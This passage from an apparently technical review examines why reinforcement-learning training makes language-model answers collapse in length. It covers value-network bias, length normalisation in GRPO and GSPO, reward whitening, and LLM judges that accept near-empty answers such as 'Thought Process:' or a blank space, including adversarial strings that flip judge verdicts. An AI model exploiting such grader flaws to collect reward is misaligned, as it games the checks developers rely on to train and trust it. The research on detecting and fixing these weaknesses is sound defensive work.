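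The same model can learn to write too little or too much. In *Reasoning Under 1 Billion* (2025), a Qwen model with half a billion parameters learned to solve grade-school maths problems under several reward schemes. One scheme included a reward for giving an integer. That reward rose sharply as the responses shrank to as few as 10 tokens, containing only digits. Under another scheme, meant to manage length, the model wrote up to the token limit early in training, although none of the reward's components improved. The change in reward explains the short responses fairly well, but not the long ones.

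### When the value network starts out wrong

PPO can also push a policy towards stopping even when the rewards don't favour it. The cause is the value network, which predicts the future reward at each position and often starts as a copy of the reward model. Huang and colleagues initialised theirs this way, and their reward models gave meaningful scores only at the EOS token. In one example, the scores were between about −4 and −7 for most of the summary and ended at 0.65.

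One might infer that such a network makes early EOS tokens look better than expected. If the prediction in mid-sentence is −5 and a premature stop scores −3, the stop beats the prediction by 2. But the low prediction flatters every other token at that position too, so it matters which of them gains more. PPO usually settles this with generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which computes the advantage of the token at position t as

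A_t = δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + …

where δ is the reward at a position plus the change in the predicted value from that position to the next. Once the completion has ended, the predicted value is zero. The setting λ, often 0.95, reduces the weight of later surprises.

Suppose the network predicts −5 at every position, and a full answer would end 50 tokens later with a score of 0.65. If the model continues the answer, the prediction error is zero until the end, where it is 0.65 − (−5) = 5.65. The token that continued the answer receives that error at a weight of 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.08. A premature stop token receives its full prediction error because the answer ends there.

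| Predicted value in mid-sentence | λ | Advantage of stopping now | Advantage of going on |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 (too low) | 0.95 | +2.0 | +0.4 |
| −5 (too low) | 1 | +2.0 | +5.7 |
| 0.65 (accurate) | 0.95 | −3.7 | 0 |

With these made-up numbers, PPO prefers a premature stop to a much better full answer only if the value network's predictions are too low and λ is below 1. Correcting the predictions or setting λ to 1 is enough to make it prefer the full answer. This gives a testable prediction that correcting the value network should prevent the collapse even if the policy's λ stays at 0.95.

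Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on difficult maths problems that call for long written reasoning. A rule-based checker scored only the final answer, giving 1 if it was correct and −1 if it was wrong, and there was no KL penalty. When they started the value network from a reward model and set the advantage-estimation parameter λ to 0.95, the outputs became much shorter soon after training began, and accuracy fell.

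The checker was unlikely to score short answers higher, so Yuan and colleagues looked at the advantages. The value network gave lower values to earlier tokens, which biased their advantages upwards, most of all at the start of the completion. They then froze the policy and trained the value network on the policy's own completions and their actual rewards before starting PPO, and the collapse in length disappeared. With the policy's λ still at 0.95, the modified method solved 41.3% of problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, against 5.6% for ordinary PPO. The modified method also used a λ of 1 when training the value network, so the gain in accuracy doesn't come from the better starting point alone.

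This supports the prediction but doesn't confirm the whole mechanism. Yuan and colleagues argue that the upward bias makes the policy favour early tokens and hence short answers. But most early tokens continue the text, so making them more likely would not by itself shorten anything. Explaining the shorter answers requires comparing an EOS token with the alternatives at the same position, and their plots show advantages only by position. They also report much shorter outputs, not empty ones. *VAPO* (2025), which describes a later training method, repeats the diagnosis but credits it to Yuan and colleagues, so it adds little independent evidence.

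The results from Huang and colleagues are evidence against the mechanism in the table. They initialised the value network in a similar way and used the same λ of 0.95, yet most of their runs went well: the GPT judge preferred their best large model's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. Their completions could be at most 53 tokens long, so the final score had to pass back through far fewer tokens than in long mathematical reasoning. Their reward models may also have scored unfinished summaries so low that stopping early still appeared worse than continuing, whereas the maths checker gave −1 to any wrong answer, whatever its length. A more direct test would keep the uncorrected value network and set the policy's λ to 1. If the mechanism is right, the early pressure to stop should disappear.

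## How averaging over tokens and normalising rewards favour short answers

Completions can get shorter or longer during training even when every advantage is accurate and the reward ignores length. The loss combines the updates from thousands of tokens into one, and a common way of doing this gives a token in a short completion more weight than a token in a long one.

### The division by length in GRPO

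Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, described this bias in GRPO. For a group of G completions to one prompt, GRPO maximises

J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) Σₜ min( ρᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ )

where Lᵢ is the length of completion i and Aᵢ is its advantage. The ratio ρᵢₜ is the current probability of token t divided by its probability when the policy generated it. The ratio starts at 1 and moves as the optimiser makes several updates on the same batch. Once it has moved by more than ε in the direction that the advantage calls for, the token stops contributing.

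While the ratios are still 1, each token's update has the weight Aᵢ/(G × Lᵢ). If two correct answers have the same advantage but one has 10 tokens and the other has 100, each token of the short answer gets ten times the weight of each token of the long one. The ordinary policy gradient doesn't divide by length, so it would weight all 110 tokens equally.

Suppose the policy has just written a correct result. It can emit the EOS token as its tenth token, or add remarks and stop at token 100. Both answers earn the same reward, and so have the same advantage A. But the update weights the EOS token at position 10 in proportion to A/10 and the token that begins the remarks in proportion to A/100, so on average it makes stopping more likely.

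When the answer is wrong, the advantage A is negative. The EOS token at position 10 then gets ten times the downward push, so the policy learns to keep writing after a mistake.

The net effect on length depends on the mix of answers in the group. GRPO's advantages sum to zero, so in a group of eight, one correct answer at +2.65 carries the same total weight as seven wrong ones at −0.38. If right and wrong answers had the same lengths, and the policy stopped equally readily after both, the pressures towards brevity and length would cancel. They don't cancel if the lengths differ, because adding 90 tokens to a 10-token answer lowers 1/L by 0.09, while adding them to a 200-token answer lowers it by less than 0.002. The pressure towards brevity therefore tends to be stronger when the correct answers are shorter, and the pressure towards length tends to be stronger when the wrong answers are shorter.

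The two pressures also can't cancel out if training uses only one kind of answer. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) points out that GRPO should favour short responses when it trains only on correct answers and long ones when it trains only on wrong answers. Consistent with this, *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a model trained only on correct responses wrote shorter outputs than one trained on both correct and wrong ones.

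*Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that hard training problems lengthen answers because they produce more wrong answers. This argument is weaker than it seems, because in a group of eight, seven wrong answers carry no more total weight than the one correct answer, and a group with no correct answer carries no weight. Hard problems may also take more steps to solve.

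### Removing the division

Liu, Chen and colleagues proposed a corrected version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"). It replaces Lᵢ with a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens, and does not divide the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

The experiment compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO on a Qwen2.5 base model with 1.5 billion parameters, using questions from MATH, a set of competition problems. A correct final answer earned a reward of 1 and anything else earned 0. Answers grew longer under both versions. With GRPO they kept growing after the reward had nearly stopped improving, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were also substantially shorter on test benchmarks. GRPO's division by length may have made answers longer in this test, the opposite of a length collapse.

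The test doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length, because Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. The standard deviation is the same for every completion to a prompt, so dividing by it can't directly favour a short answer over a long one, but it does change how much each prompt counts. With one correct answer in eight, the division triples the advantages, and with four in eight it doubles them. Lambert notes that without this division, hard prompts with a single success count for less, although they may be the most useful ones.

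Other measurements show long wrong answers under GRPO. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that wrong answers tended to be longer than correct ones in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. *R²PO* (2026) compared a GRPO model after 100 training steps with a later version on 100 grade-school maths problems. Correct answers stayed at about 212 tokens, while wrong ones grew from 281 to 295. This is weak evidence because the increase is only 5% and was measured only on the problems the models got wrong.

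The bias also occurs in implementations of PPO. PPO's formula doesn't divide by length, but Liu, Chen and colleagues found that all five open-source implementations they checked do, including the widely used TRL, OpenRLHF and verl. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every sequence fills a context of the same fixed length.

Lambert describes three ways of combining the token losses. For a batch of one 10-token and one 100-token answer, with a maximum length of 1,000, they give these weights:

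| Rule | Each token of the 10-token answer | Each token of the 100-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average within each completion, then across completions (GRPO) | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Average over all tokens in the batch (DAPO) | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Divide by the maximum length (Dr. GRPO) | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

The comparison within a row matters much more than the overall scale, because common optimisers largely adjust for scale. Lambert also warns that the balance can change when the software saves memory by processing a batch in pieces and adding up the gradients. If the two answers fall into separate pieces and the code averages over the tokens in each piece, DAPO's rule gives exactly the weights in the GRPO row, which brings back the length bias it was meant to avoid.

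Equal weight per token may not be neutral either. If wrong answers are three times as long as correct ones, they get three times the total weight. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) treats this as a separate bias of token averaging. Liu, Chen and colleagues' formula divides by a fixed maximum, which has the same effect within a group, but they call it unbiased because it follows the policy gradient for expected reward. The disagreement is over whether the weights should keep the average update pointed at higher reward, as equal weight per token does, or keep long answers from dominating a batch, as equal weight per completion does.

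### GSPO and shrinking answers

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) is a variant of GRPO that computes one ratio for the whole completion instead of one per token:

sᵢ = (ρᵢ₁ × ρᵢ₂ × … × ρᵢL)^(1/L)

This is the geometric mean of the token ratios, which keeps the ratio from becoming extreme in long completions. If every token has become 1% more likely, a 10-token completion is about 10% more likely and a 100-token completion about 170% more likely, but GSPO gives both a ratio of 1.01. *ReSPO* (2026) argues that the correction for reusing old samples then depends on length, and *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) calls the ratio stable but biased.

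GSPO's objective multiplies each advantage by this ratio and averages over the group. It divides by length only through the ratio's exponent, 1/L, so when the log-probability of one token rises, the log of the ratio rises by only 1/L as much. *HISPO* (2026) writes out the gradient, which has the factor 1/L in front of the sum over tokens, as in GRPO.

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* that GSPO's clipping makes the bias worse. GRPO drops single tokens whose ratios have moved too far, whereas GSPO drops whole completions, which removes many more tokens. Their settings also had uneven limits, so GSPO dropped a wrong answer once its ratio fell below 0.998 but a correct one only once its ratio rose above 1.0025. They say GSPO therefore drops more wrong answers than correct ones. The correct answers then dominate the update, and among them,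 dividing by length favours the short ones.

This is a sensible explanation of how the two pressures could become unbalanced, but the paper includes no counts of clipped completions to support it.

Their correction, LUSPO, multiplies each completion's term by its length, which cancels the 1/L. They trained two text models on maths problems with each method:

| Model | Mean length, GSPO | Mean length, LUSPO | AIME 2024 score, GSPO | AIME 2024 score, LUSPO |
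|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 2,611 | 3,940 | 11.8% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,757 | 11,014 | 76.7% | 83.6% |

The lengths are token counts for answers to validation problems. GSPO's answers were 34% and 39% shorter than LUSPO's but still thousands of tokens long.

The clearest length collapse occurred in Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that takes images as well as text. When only the loss function changed, its responses grew longer under GRPO, grew steadily shorter under GSPO, and stayed at a stable length under LUSPO. Because LUSPO keeps GSPO's ratio and clipping, this comparison is better evidence that dividing by length shortens responses than the Dr. GRPO test was.

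The model still answered questions after this collapse. Its average score over six benchmarks rose from 39.2 before training to 43.6 with GSPO, 44.0 with GRPO and 45.6 with LUSPO. A model that returned mostly empty completions would have scored far below 39.2.

Response length depended on the training data as well as the loss. When Liu, Yin and colleagues added a set of harder maths problems, each paired with a blank image, responses grew longer under GSPO too, which they attribute to the more complex reasoning these problems need. GSPO had shortened answers on a dataset where short ones apparently did well enough, so the loss alone doesn't explain the shortening.

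Their reward included a length penalty, but for the vision-language model it applied only beyond 3,584 tokens, so it can't have made already short answers even shorter. The reward also gave 0.5 for following a prescribed format with separate reasoning and answer, and one point for a correct answer. An empty completion would have earned neither.

### Rescaling rewards in PPO

Some PPO code has an option called reward whitening, which can shorten completions in a different way. For each small batch, the code computes the mean m and the standard deviation σ of the rewards and replaces every reward r with

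(r − m)/σ + m

Rescaling without shifting the mean adds m back at the end, which keeps the average reward the same and changes only the spread. In PPO, however, every token has a reward, and most are close to zero because the reward model's score is applied only at the EOS token.

If every summary in a batch has 50 tokens and scores 3, and we ignore the KL penalty, each summary has 49 rewards of 0 and one of 3, so m is 0.06 and σ is 0.42. Whitening turns the 3 into 7.06 and each 0 into −0.083. The total is still 3, but every token except the last now reduces it. A 25-token summary in the same batch, also scoring 3, would total 5.07. A summary that stopped at the first position would need a score of only about 1.3 to match the full one, compared with 3 without whitening.

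Whitening therefore adds a per-token penalty to a reward that had none. This happens when the mean reward is positive and the standard deviation is below 1. If the mean is negative and the standard deviation is still below 1, each token receives a bonus instead. Dividing by the standard deviation without subtracting the mean would keep zero rewards at zero and avoid the problem.

Huang and colleagues trained their summarisation models with and without whitening. The whitened models wrote shorter summaries, and the GPT judge preferred them to human-written summaries less often. Among summaries of similar length, the two versions did about equally well. The judge also tended to favour longer summaries, so most of the drop in win rate probably comes from length rather than worse content. The paper gives the lengths and win rates only in charts.

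Huang and colleagues don't explain why whitening shortened the summaries. The penalty whitening puts on each token would explain it if the average reward was positive. This is plausible because they had set the reward model to give human-written summaries an average score of zero, and PPO then raised the policy's scores. The task called only for short summaries, so the result is weak evidence about long reasoning. They also report shorter summaries, not empty ones.

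Their code also whitens the advantages, and there it removes the mean entirely. This is safer because subtracting the same number from every advantage only changes the baseline, while subtracting it from every reward adds up over all the tokens still to come.

### Whether weighting alone can empty the answers

The weights in the loss scale an advantage without changing its sign. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and anything else, including an empty completion, earns 0. A group of eight contains one correct answer and six wrong ones, each 100 tokens long, and one empty completion. The empty completion has an advantage of −0.38 and the correct answer +2.65. GRPO then divides by length, which leaves the empty completion's only token, EOS, at −0.38 and each token of the correct answer at +0.027. Under this reward, dividing by length discourages empty completions, because the push against stopping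 at once is about 14 times as strong as the push towards any token of the correct answer.

Dividing by length becomes dangerous if an empty completion scores above the group's average. In the earlier maths example, where a wrong answer earns −1 and an empty completion 0, the empty completion in the same group gets +0.90 and the correct answer +2.33. If the correct answer is 100 tokens long, each of its tokens gets only +0.023, while the EOS token of the empty completion gets the full +0.90, about 39 times as much. The policy therefore learns long correct answers more slowly than it otherwise would relative to the empty one, and is less likely to pass a 50% success rate in time to avoid a collapse.

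Loss weighting could still indirectly raise the probability of stopping at the first position, because all positions share the same EOS token. But if the reward gives empty completions the lowest score, training would strongly lower the probability of any empty completion sampled alongside a correct answer, as just described.

The same reasoning applies to the code-editing model whose outputs shrank to about four tokens. If those outputs earned zero reward, like any failed edit, averaging over the tokens in each completion would have discouraged them more strongly than long failures. Dividing by length is therefore unlikely to have caused the collapse.

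None of these experiments shows loss weighting producing near-empty completions when the reward scores them no better than other failures. The nearest case is *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), in which a model trained with plain GRPO to reason about sound recordings ended with an average response length near zero. The paper attributes this to the reward, which depended only on the outcome, so a short answer could earn full reward without any reasoning. Its comparison runs changed the reward but not the loss formula, so dividing by length may also have sped up the decline. With a reward like this, the division can keep favouring shorter correct completions until only the answer is left. If the policy cuts the answer too, the completion is wrong, and dividing by length then discourages it from being so short.

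## Graders that give credit to near-empty answers

A grader can also give an empty or near-empty completion a high score by mistake. Programs that compare a final answer with a known one rarely make this kind of mistake. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three such programs on maths answers and found that more than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct. But they also rejected about 14% of the correct answers, often because of an unusual format. Many developers therefore use an LLM judge, a language model that reads the question, the completion and a reference answer and decides whether the completion is correct.

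### A run that ended in "Thought Process:"

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe a training run that collapsed under such a judge. They used REINFORCE to train Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions from the web-derived WebInstructSub dataset, with normalised rewards, four completions per question and a KL penalty coefficient of 0.01. Each completion earned a reward of 1 if the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, answered yes and 0 if it answered no. During training, completions fell below 30 tokens while the KL divergence from the reference model rose sharply.

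Zhao and colleagues then gave the trained model 5,000 other questions from the same collection:

| Completion | Share |
|---|---|
| "Thought Process:" | 94.26% |
| "Let's solve this problem step by step." | 3.00% |
| Eleven similar openers | 1.98% |

These completions are near-empty but not empty, so an alarm that counts empty strings would have stayed silent throughout.

The judge marked about 90% of these completions as correct. A full solution would have had to pass more than 90% of the time to earn a higher average reward than "Thought Process:", and a KL penalty this weak does little to counter that kind of reward gap. The paper also shows a run that didn't collapse, but it gives detailed settings only for the one that did, so it's unclear why their outcomes differed. The judge's errors are still the obvious explanation for the collapse, because the policy ended up writing almost only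 what the judge wrongly accepted.

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on maths problems. A program checked each answer, and a 1.5-billion-parameter language model reviewed the answers that the program rejected. When they used a reviewer that they had fine-tuned for the job, the training reward jumped after about 450 iterations, but GPT-4o, acting as an independent judge, found that the answers were getting much worse. The policy had learned to output either a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or a long stretch of gibberish. The program rejected these outputs, but the reviewer then accepted them. A faulty grader can therefore lengthen completions as well as shorten them.

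The original reviewer, before fine-tuning, didn't cause a collapse. But in a separate test on fixed responses, it accepted bare symbols 23.6% of the time, not much less than the fine-tuned version's 29.5%. Huang and colleagues suspect their policy was too weak to exploit the original reviewer. Chance may also have contributed, since a policy has to sample a bad completion before training can reinforce it.

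### Ten minimal responses and twelve judges

After the collapse, Zhao and colleagues tested twelve judges on ten responses that contain no answer. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six were "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", "Solution", and the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The researchers submitted each response as the whole answer to every question in five benchmarks. Three cover maths: GSM8K (grade-school problems), MATH (competition problems) and past AIME papers. The other two, Multi-subject RLVR and NaturalReasoning, cover a wider range of subjects.

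The table gives the share of responses that each judge wrongly accepted. The worst case is the highest rate for any one response on any one benchmark.

| Judge | Average | Blank space on MATH | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 92.4% | 95.1% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 76.9% | 91.2% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 70.0% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 29.0% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 49.4% | 54.1% |
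| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 23.8% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 66.8% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 8.5% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 0.2% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-32B | 0.8% | 0.0% | 5.4% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 2.9% |

Researchers fine-tuned Omni-Judge, General-Verifier, Multi-sub RM and the two Master-RMs for judging. The rest are general-purpose chat models, all from 2025 or earlier.

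A grader's average acceptance rate for near-empty answers can hide a serious flaw. General-Verifier accepted "Solution" on only 0.6% of MATH problems, but it accepted a blank space on 66.8% of them and "Thought process:" on 87.0% of AIME problems. A policy needs only one such answer that works, so the highest rate is a better guide to the risk in training than the average. The rate also depends on the subject. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space on more than half of the MATH problems but on none of the Multi-subject RLVR questions.

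The blank space is the closest of the ten to an empty completion. In the judge's prompt, the two differ by one invisible character.

Ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal this weakness. On real attempts at an answer, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders almost as closely as GPT-4o did, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 against 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Clearer instructions may not help much, because the general-purpose judges already had instructions to answer no if a solution was unclear or incomplete.

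### Judge size, reasoning and the question

Zhao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters as judges and found that larger models were not consistently better at rejecting minimal responses. The smallest model accepted the fewest, but its verdicts on real answers agreed with GPT-4o's only slightly more often than chance (kappa of 0.10). The rate of false acceptances rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

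Their tentative explanation for the largest models is that the judge solves the problem itself, finds that its own answer matches the reference and says yes, without properly considering the submitted answer. They had noticed Claude 4 Sonnet doing this occasionally. A judge that can't see the question can't solve it, so they repeated the test with the question removed from the prompt. In another test, they kept the question but asked the judge to reason step by step, and took the majority verdict of five attempts. The table gives Qwen2.5-72B's average error rates over the ten responses:

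| Benchmark | Standard prompt | Question removed | Reasoning and voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.6% | 0.0% | 95.5% |
| MATH | 78.7% | 2.8% | 81.0% |
| AIME | 54.0% | 0.0% | 38.1% |
| Multi-subject RLVR | 51.4% | 4.9% | 5.3% |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% | 50.1% | 34.5% |

Removing the question nearly eliminated the errors on maths, as the explanation predicts. The explanation also fits the results for the 7-billion-parameter judge. With reasoning and voting, its error rate rose from 12.8% to 87.6% on GSM8K, where it can presumably solve most problems, but only from 3.9% to 4.2% on the much harder AIME. The explanation fits NaturalReasoning less well, since the 72-billion-parameter judge still accepted half of the minimal responses without the question. Zhao and colleagues recommend removing the question for maths, but warn that judges often need it to compare open-ended answers.

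Reasoning and voting helped in some cases and hurt in others. LLaMA3-8B's error rate on MATH fell from 85.6% to 42.5%, while LLaMA3-70B's on GSM8K rose from 83.4% to 96.7%. Voting can only correct errors that a judge makes less than half the time. If a judge wrongly accepts a response 70% of the time, the majority of five independent votes will accept it about 84% of the time. The experiment introduced reasoning and voting together, so it can't separate their effects.

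Huang and colleagues found a much lower error rate for Qwen2.5-72B, the judge from the collapsed run. In their test on 471 maths problems, it accepted bare symbols only 0.4% of the time, whereas Zhao and colleagues reported 77% to 87% for punctuation marks on MATH. Differences in the prompts may explain much of this gap. Huang and colleagues mention adding the question to the prompt for their fine-tuned judges, which suggests that their general-purpose judges didn't see it.

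### Teaching a judge to reject openers

Blocking a list of known phrases would not solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues searched about 1.5 million sentences and words for ones close in meaning to their English openers, then tested six of them with GPT-4o as the grader. GPT-4o marked one of the six correct on half of the GSM8K problems.

To remedy this, they trained a judge on many openers. They started with 160,000 existing examples, each with a question, a reference answer, a model's response and a verdict. For 20,000 of these questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution, kept only the first sentence and labelled it wrong. The first sentence typically states what the problem asks for without solving any of it. They added these to the original examples and fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on all 180,000 to produce the Master Reward Models (Master-RMs). None of the ten test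 responses appeared in the added data.

The smaller Master-RM wrongly accepted 0.1% of the minimal responses on average, and the larger one 0.8%. Both also remained good at ordinary judging. The smaller one's agreement with human graders, measured by kappa, was 0.90, the same as GPT-4o's.

Ordinary training as a judge accounted for most of the drop in the average error rate. Multi-sub RM, which started from the same 7-billion-parameter model and used only the original 160,000 examples, had an average error rate of 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the untrained model. Adding the 20,000 truncated solutions lowered the average to 0.1% and the worst case from 11.5% to 2.9%. Ordinary training doesn't always help this much, as General-Verifier shows.

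Zhao and colleagues tested the Master-RMs only on fixed responses and did not repeat the collapsed run with one of them as the judge. The closest evidence from training comes from Huang and colleagues, who used xVerify-3B, a different fine-tuned judge that gives a verdict without written reasoning. It accepted bare symbols 0.2% of the time in their fixed test. In a full training run, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's and accuracy didn't collapse. Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to the missing reasoning, which leaves a policy less to manipulate. But Qwen2.5-72B also gave verdicts without reasoning in Zhao and colleagues' main test and accepted most of the minimal responses, so omitting the reasoning is not enough to make a judge reject them.

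### How far the remedy reaches

A judge that rejects ten known responses may still accept others. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) used a judge's own predictions of likely next words to find short, natural strings that change its verdict from no to yes. They counted a question as vulnerable if any string in a pool, often of several hundred, worked on it. More than 90% of questions were vulnerable in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and benchmark. For the ten responses from Zhao and colleagues, the average over the same judges ranged from about 54% to 97%, depending on the benchmark. The larger pool had many more chances to succeed, and a typical single string worked on about 30% of questions.

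The ten original responses fooled Master-RM on almost no questions, but at least one string from the larger pool fooled it on 2% to 10% of them. When Li and colleagues attached the strings to a written-out wrong answer, Master-RM rejected every one. But they found the strings by searching other models, so a search aimed at Master-RM, or a policy trained against it, might find more that work.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned judges on the strings they had found. On strings from other model families, Qwen3-30B's error rate fell from 98.3% to 0.4%. The same method failed for Omni-Judge, whose error rate went from 30.4% to 32.3%. Omni-Judge's rate fell to 10.0% when they gave equal weight to nine kinds of string, most of which had been rare in the training pool. A fresh search then produced nearly 4,000 new strings, on which the error rates were 12.3% for Omni-Judge and 10.3% for Qwen3-30B.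 Variety in the training examples clearly helps, but even the improved judges accept some strings they have not seen.

In one of their comparisons, the Master-RM remedy had an error rate of 15.0% on Omni-Judge, against 10.0% for their own remedy. This is weak evidence about the method Zhao and colleagues actually used, because the judge in that comparison was trained on the ten test responses themselves. Zhao and colleagues trained on 20,000 truncated solutions and kept those ten responses out.

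### Runs that ended in empty completions

Li and colleagues also report entirely empty completions. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters using GRPO, with Qwen3-30B as the judge. On each of two benchmarks, they did ten runs with the original judge and ten with the version they had fine-tuned on their strings. Each run lasted 500 steps and produced 8,000 completions.

Over its 20 runs, the original judge approved 13,190 wrong completions, of which 11,594 (88%) were empty. The fine-tuned judge approved only 74 empty completions in its 20 runs. The effect on length was much less clear:

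| Outcome | Original judge | Fine-tuned judge |
|---|---|---|
| MATH: at least 200 wrong approvals | 5 of 10 runs | 0 of 10 |
| MATH: final mean length under 30 words | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| GSM8K: at least 200 wrong approvals | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GSM8K: final mean length under 30 words | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

On MATH, chance alone would produce a gap in length collapses at least this large, in the same direction, about one time in six. GSM8K showed no gap. With each judge, one run ended with completions averaging zero words. In its run, the fine-tuned judge had approved only 68 wrong completions out of 8,000, so rewards for empty text can hardly explain that collapse. Whatever the cause, once all the completions were empty, GRPO would have had no differences in reward to learn from.

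The paper follows one MATH run with the original judge in detail. The policy wrote coherent solutions until step 149, then rapidly shortened them until its completions were empty by step 170. The formula for a single choice between stopping and continuing predicts this pattern of little change for a long period, then a sudden shift. But the judge approved only 200 empty completions in this run. If the policy kept producing them until step 500, there were about 5,300, so the judge approved roughly 4%. In the MATH runs with this judge, the policy answered correctly about 15% of the time on average. At those rates, continuing would have earned more reward than stopping, so the judge's errors may not have been the main cause in this run.

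The judge's errors are enough to explain the GSM8K run that ended at zero words with the original judge. In that run, the judge wrongly approved 5,629 of the 8,000 completions, which is 43% of the 13,190 wrong approvals across all 20 runs. The total therefore mostly reflects a few bad runs.

A larger policy exploited the judge less. In three runs with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on MATH, the original judge approved 96, 164 and 191 wrong completions.

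The choice of judge made a bigger difference. All five runs with General-Verifier collapsed, and the judge wrongly approved about half of the completions. When a completion broke off before giving an answer, General-Verifier often supplied one in its own reasoning and then approved the completion. Yet in Li and colleagues' fixed test, it had accepted almost none of the ten minimal responses. That result also contradicts Zhao and colleagues' finding that it accepted a blank space 66.8% of the time on MATH. The fixed test allowed only five tokens of output, and General-Verifier normally reasons before giving a verdict, so the test may have missed many of its approvals.

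### Reward models that return a number

Reward models trained on human preferences score a completion instead of marking it right or wrong. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes the usual design, in which the network processes the prompt and completion, and a final layer converts its internal state at the last EOS token into a single number. An empty completion still ends in an EOS token, so it gets a score too.

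Training may do little to make that score sensible. In the standard model of how people choose between a pair of replies, known as Bradley–Terry, the probability that they prefer reply A to reply B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

where r is the reward model's score. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices more probable. If none of the pairs includes an empty reply, no recorded choice bears directly on its score, which then depends on how the network generalises from other texts. Empty replies are presumably rare in such data, since the point is to have people compare real answers.

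The closest measurements are of one-token replies. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports the scores that ten reward models gave every token in their vocabularies as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In a two-billion-parameter model, "LOVE" scored 4.6, while several slurs and words for violent crimes scored below −9. Reward models with similar training also ranked the tokens very differently, so even if one model gives an empty reply a low score, another may not. The vocabularies included whitespace and control tokens, so the same method could show how each model scores a reply with no visible text.

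A high score for a very short reply can be reasonable. For example, *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) tested a reward model on the question "What is the capital of Italy?" The model scored "Rome" above both "It is Rome" and a longer correct answer.

Strings that fool yes-or-no judges can also raise numerical scores. Li and colleagues inserted strings they had found with a small Llama model into 100 bad responses, which a 70-billion-parameter grader then scored from 1 to 5. The grader gave at least a 4 to 37.7% of the responses without the strings, and to an average of 80.9% with the most effective strings of each length.

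A search found no published scores for completely empty replies, either from general reward models or from ones trained to reward harmlessness. Harmlessness rewards are a concern because an empty reply contains nothing harmful. If a grader gives −1 to a harmful reply and 0 to anything else, an empty reply earns the same as a polite refusal. While the policy still writes harmful replies, training makes both empty replies and refusals more likely, but most of the gain should go to refusals if they are much more common at the start. The danger is greater with a grader that scores harm on a finer scale, because empty text could get the lowest harm score of all and earn more than even the best refusal. A helpfulness reward could outweigh that advantage, but only if it scores empty text low enough.

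Developers can measure how much credit their grader gives near-empty answers before they start training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends feeding graders a wide range of faulty outputs and looking for ones that earn a reward. For premature stops, developers can grade an empty string, a blank space and a varied set of openers on a few hundred training prompts, then compare the scores with those of the policy's current answers to the same prompts.

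## Penalties and answer-only rewards that make short answers the safe choice

Some completions reach the token limit before the model emits an EOS token, and developers have to decide what reward to give them. A bad choice can make stopping early the safest option for the policy, even if the grader never mistakes an empty answer for a good one.

### A fixed score for answers that never end

The reward models that Huang and colleagues used to train their summarisation models scored only the EOS token, so a summary that reached the 53-token limit without one had no meaningful score. They gave every such summary a score of −1, a rule they call the EOS trick, which is also meant to discourage summaries that run past the limit. They were reproducing a 2020 OpenAI model whose summaries always ended in time, and they suspected that OpenAI had used the same rule.

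In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe a much harsher version and give −10 as an example of a suitable score. They used PPO to train a 13-billion-parameter chat model with a limit of 1,024 tokens. Of the five PPO implementations they compare, only their own uses the trick.

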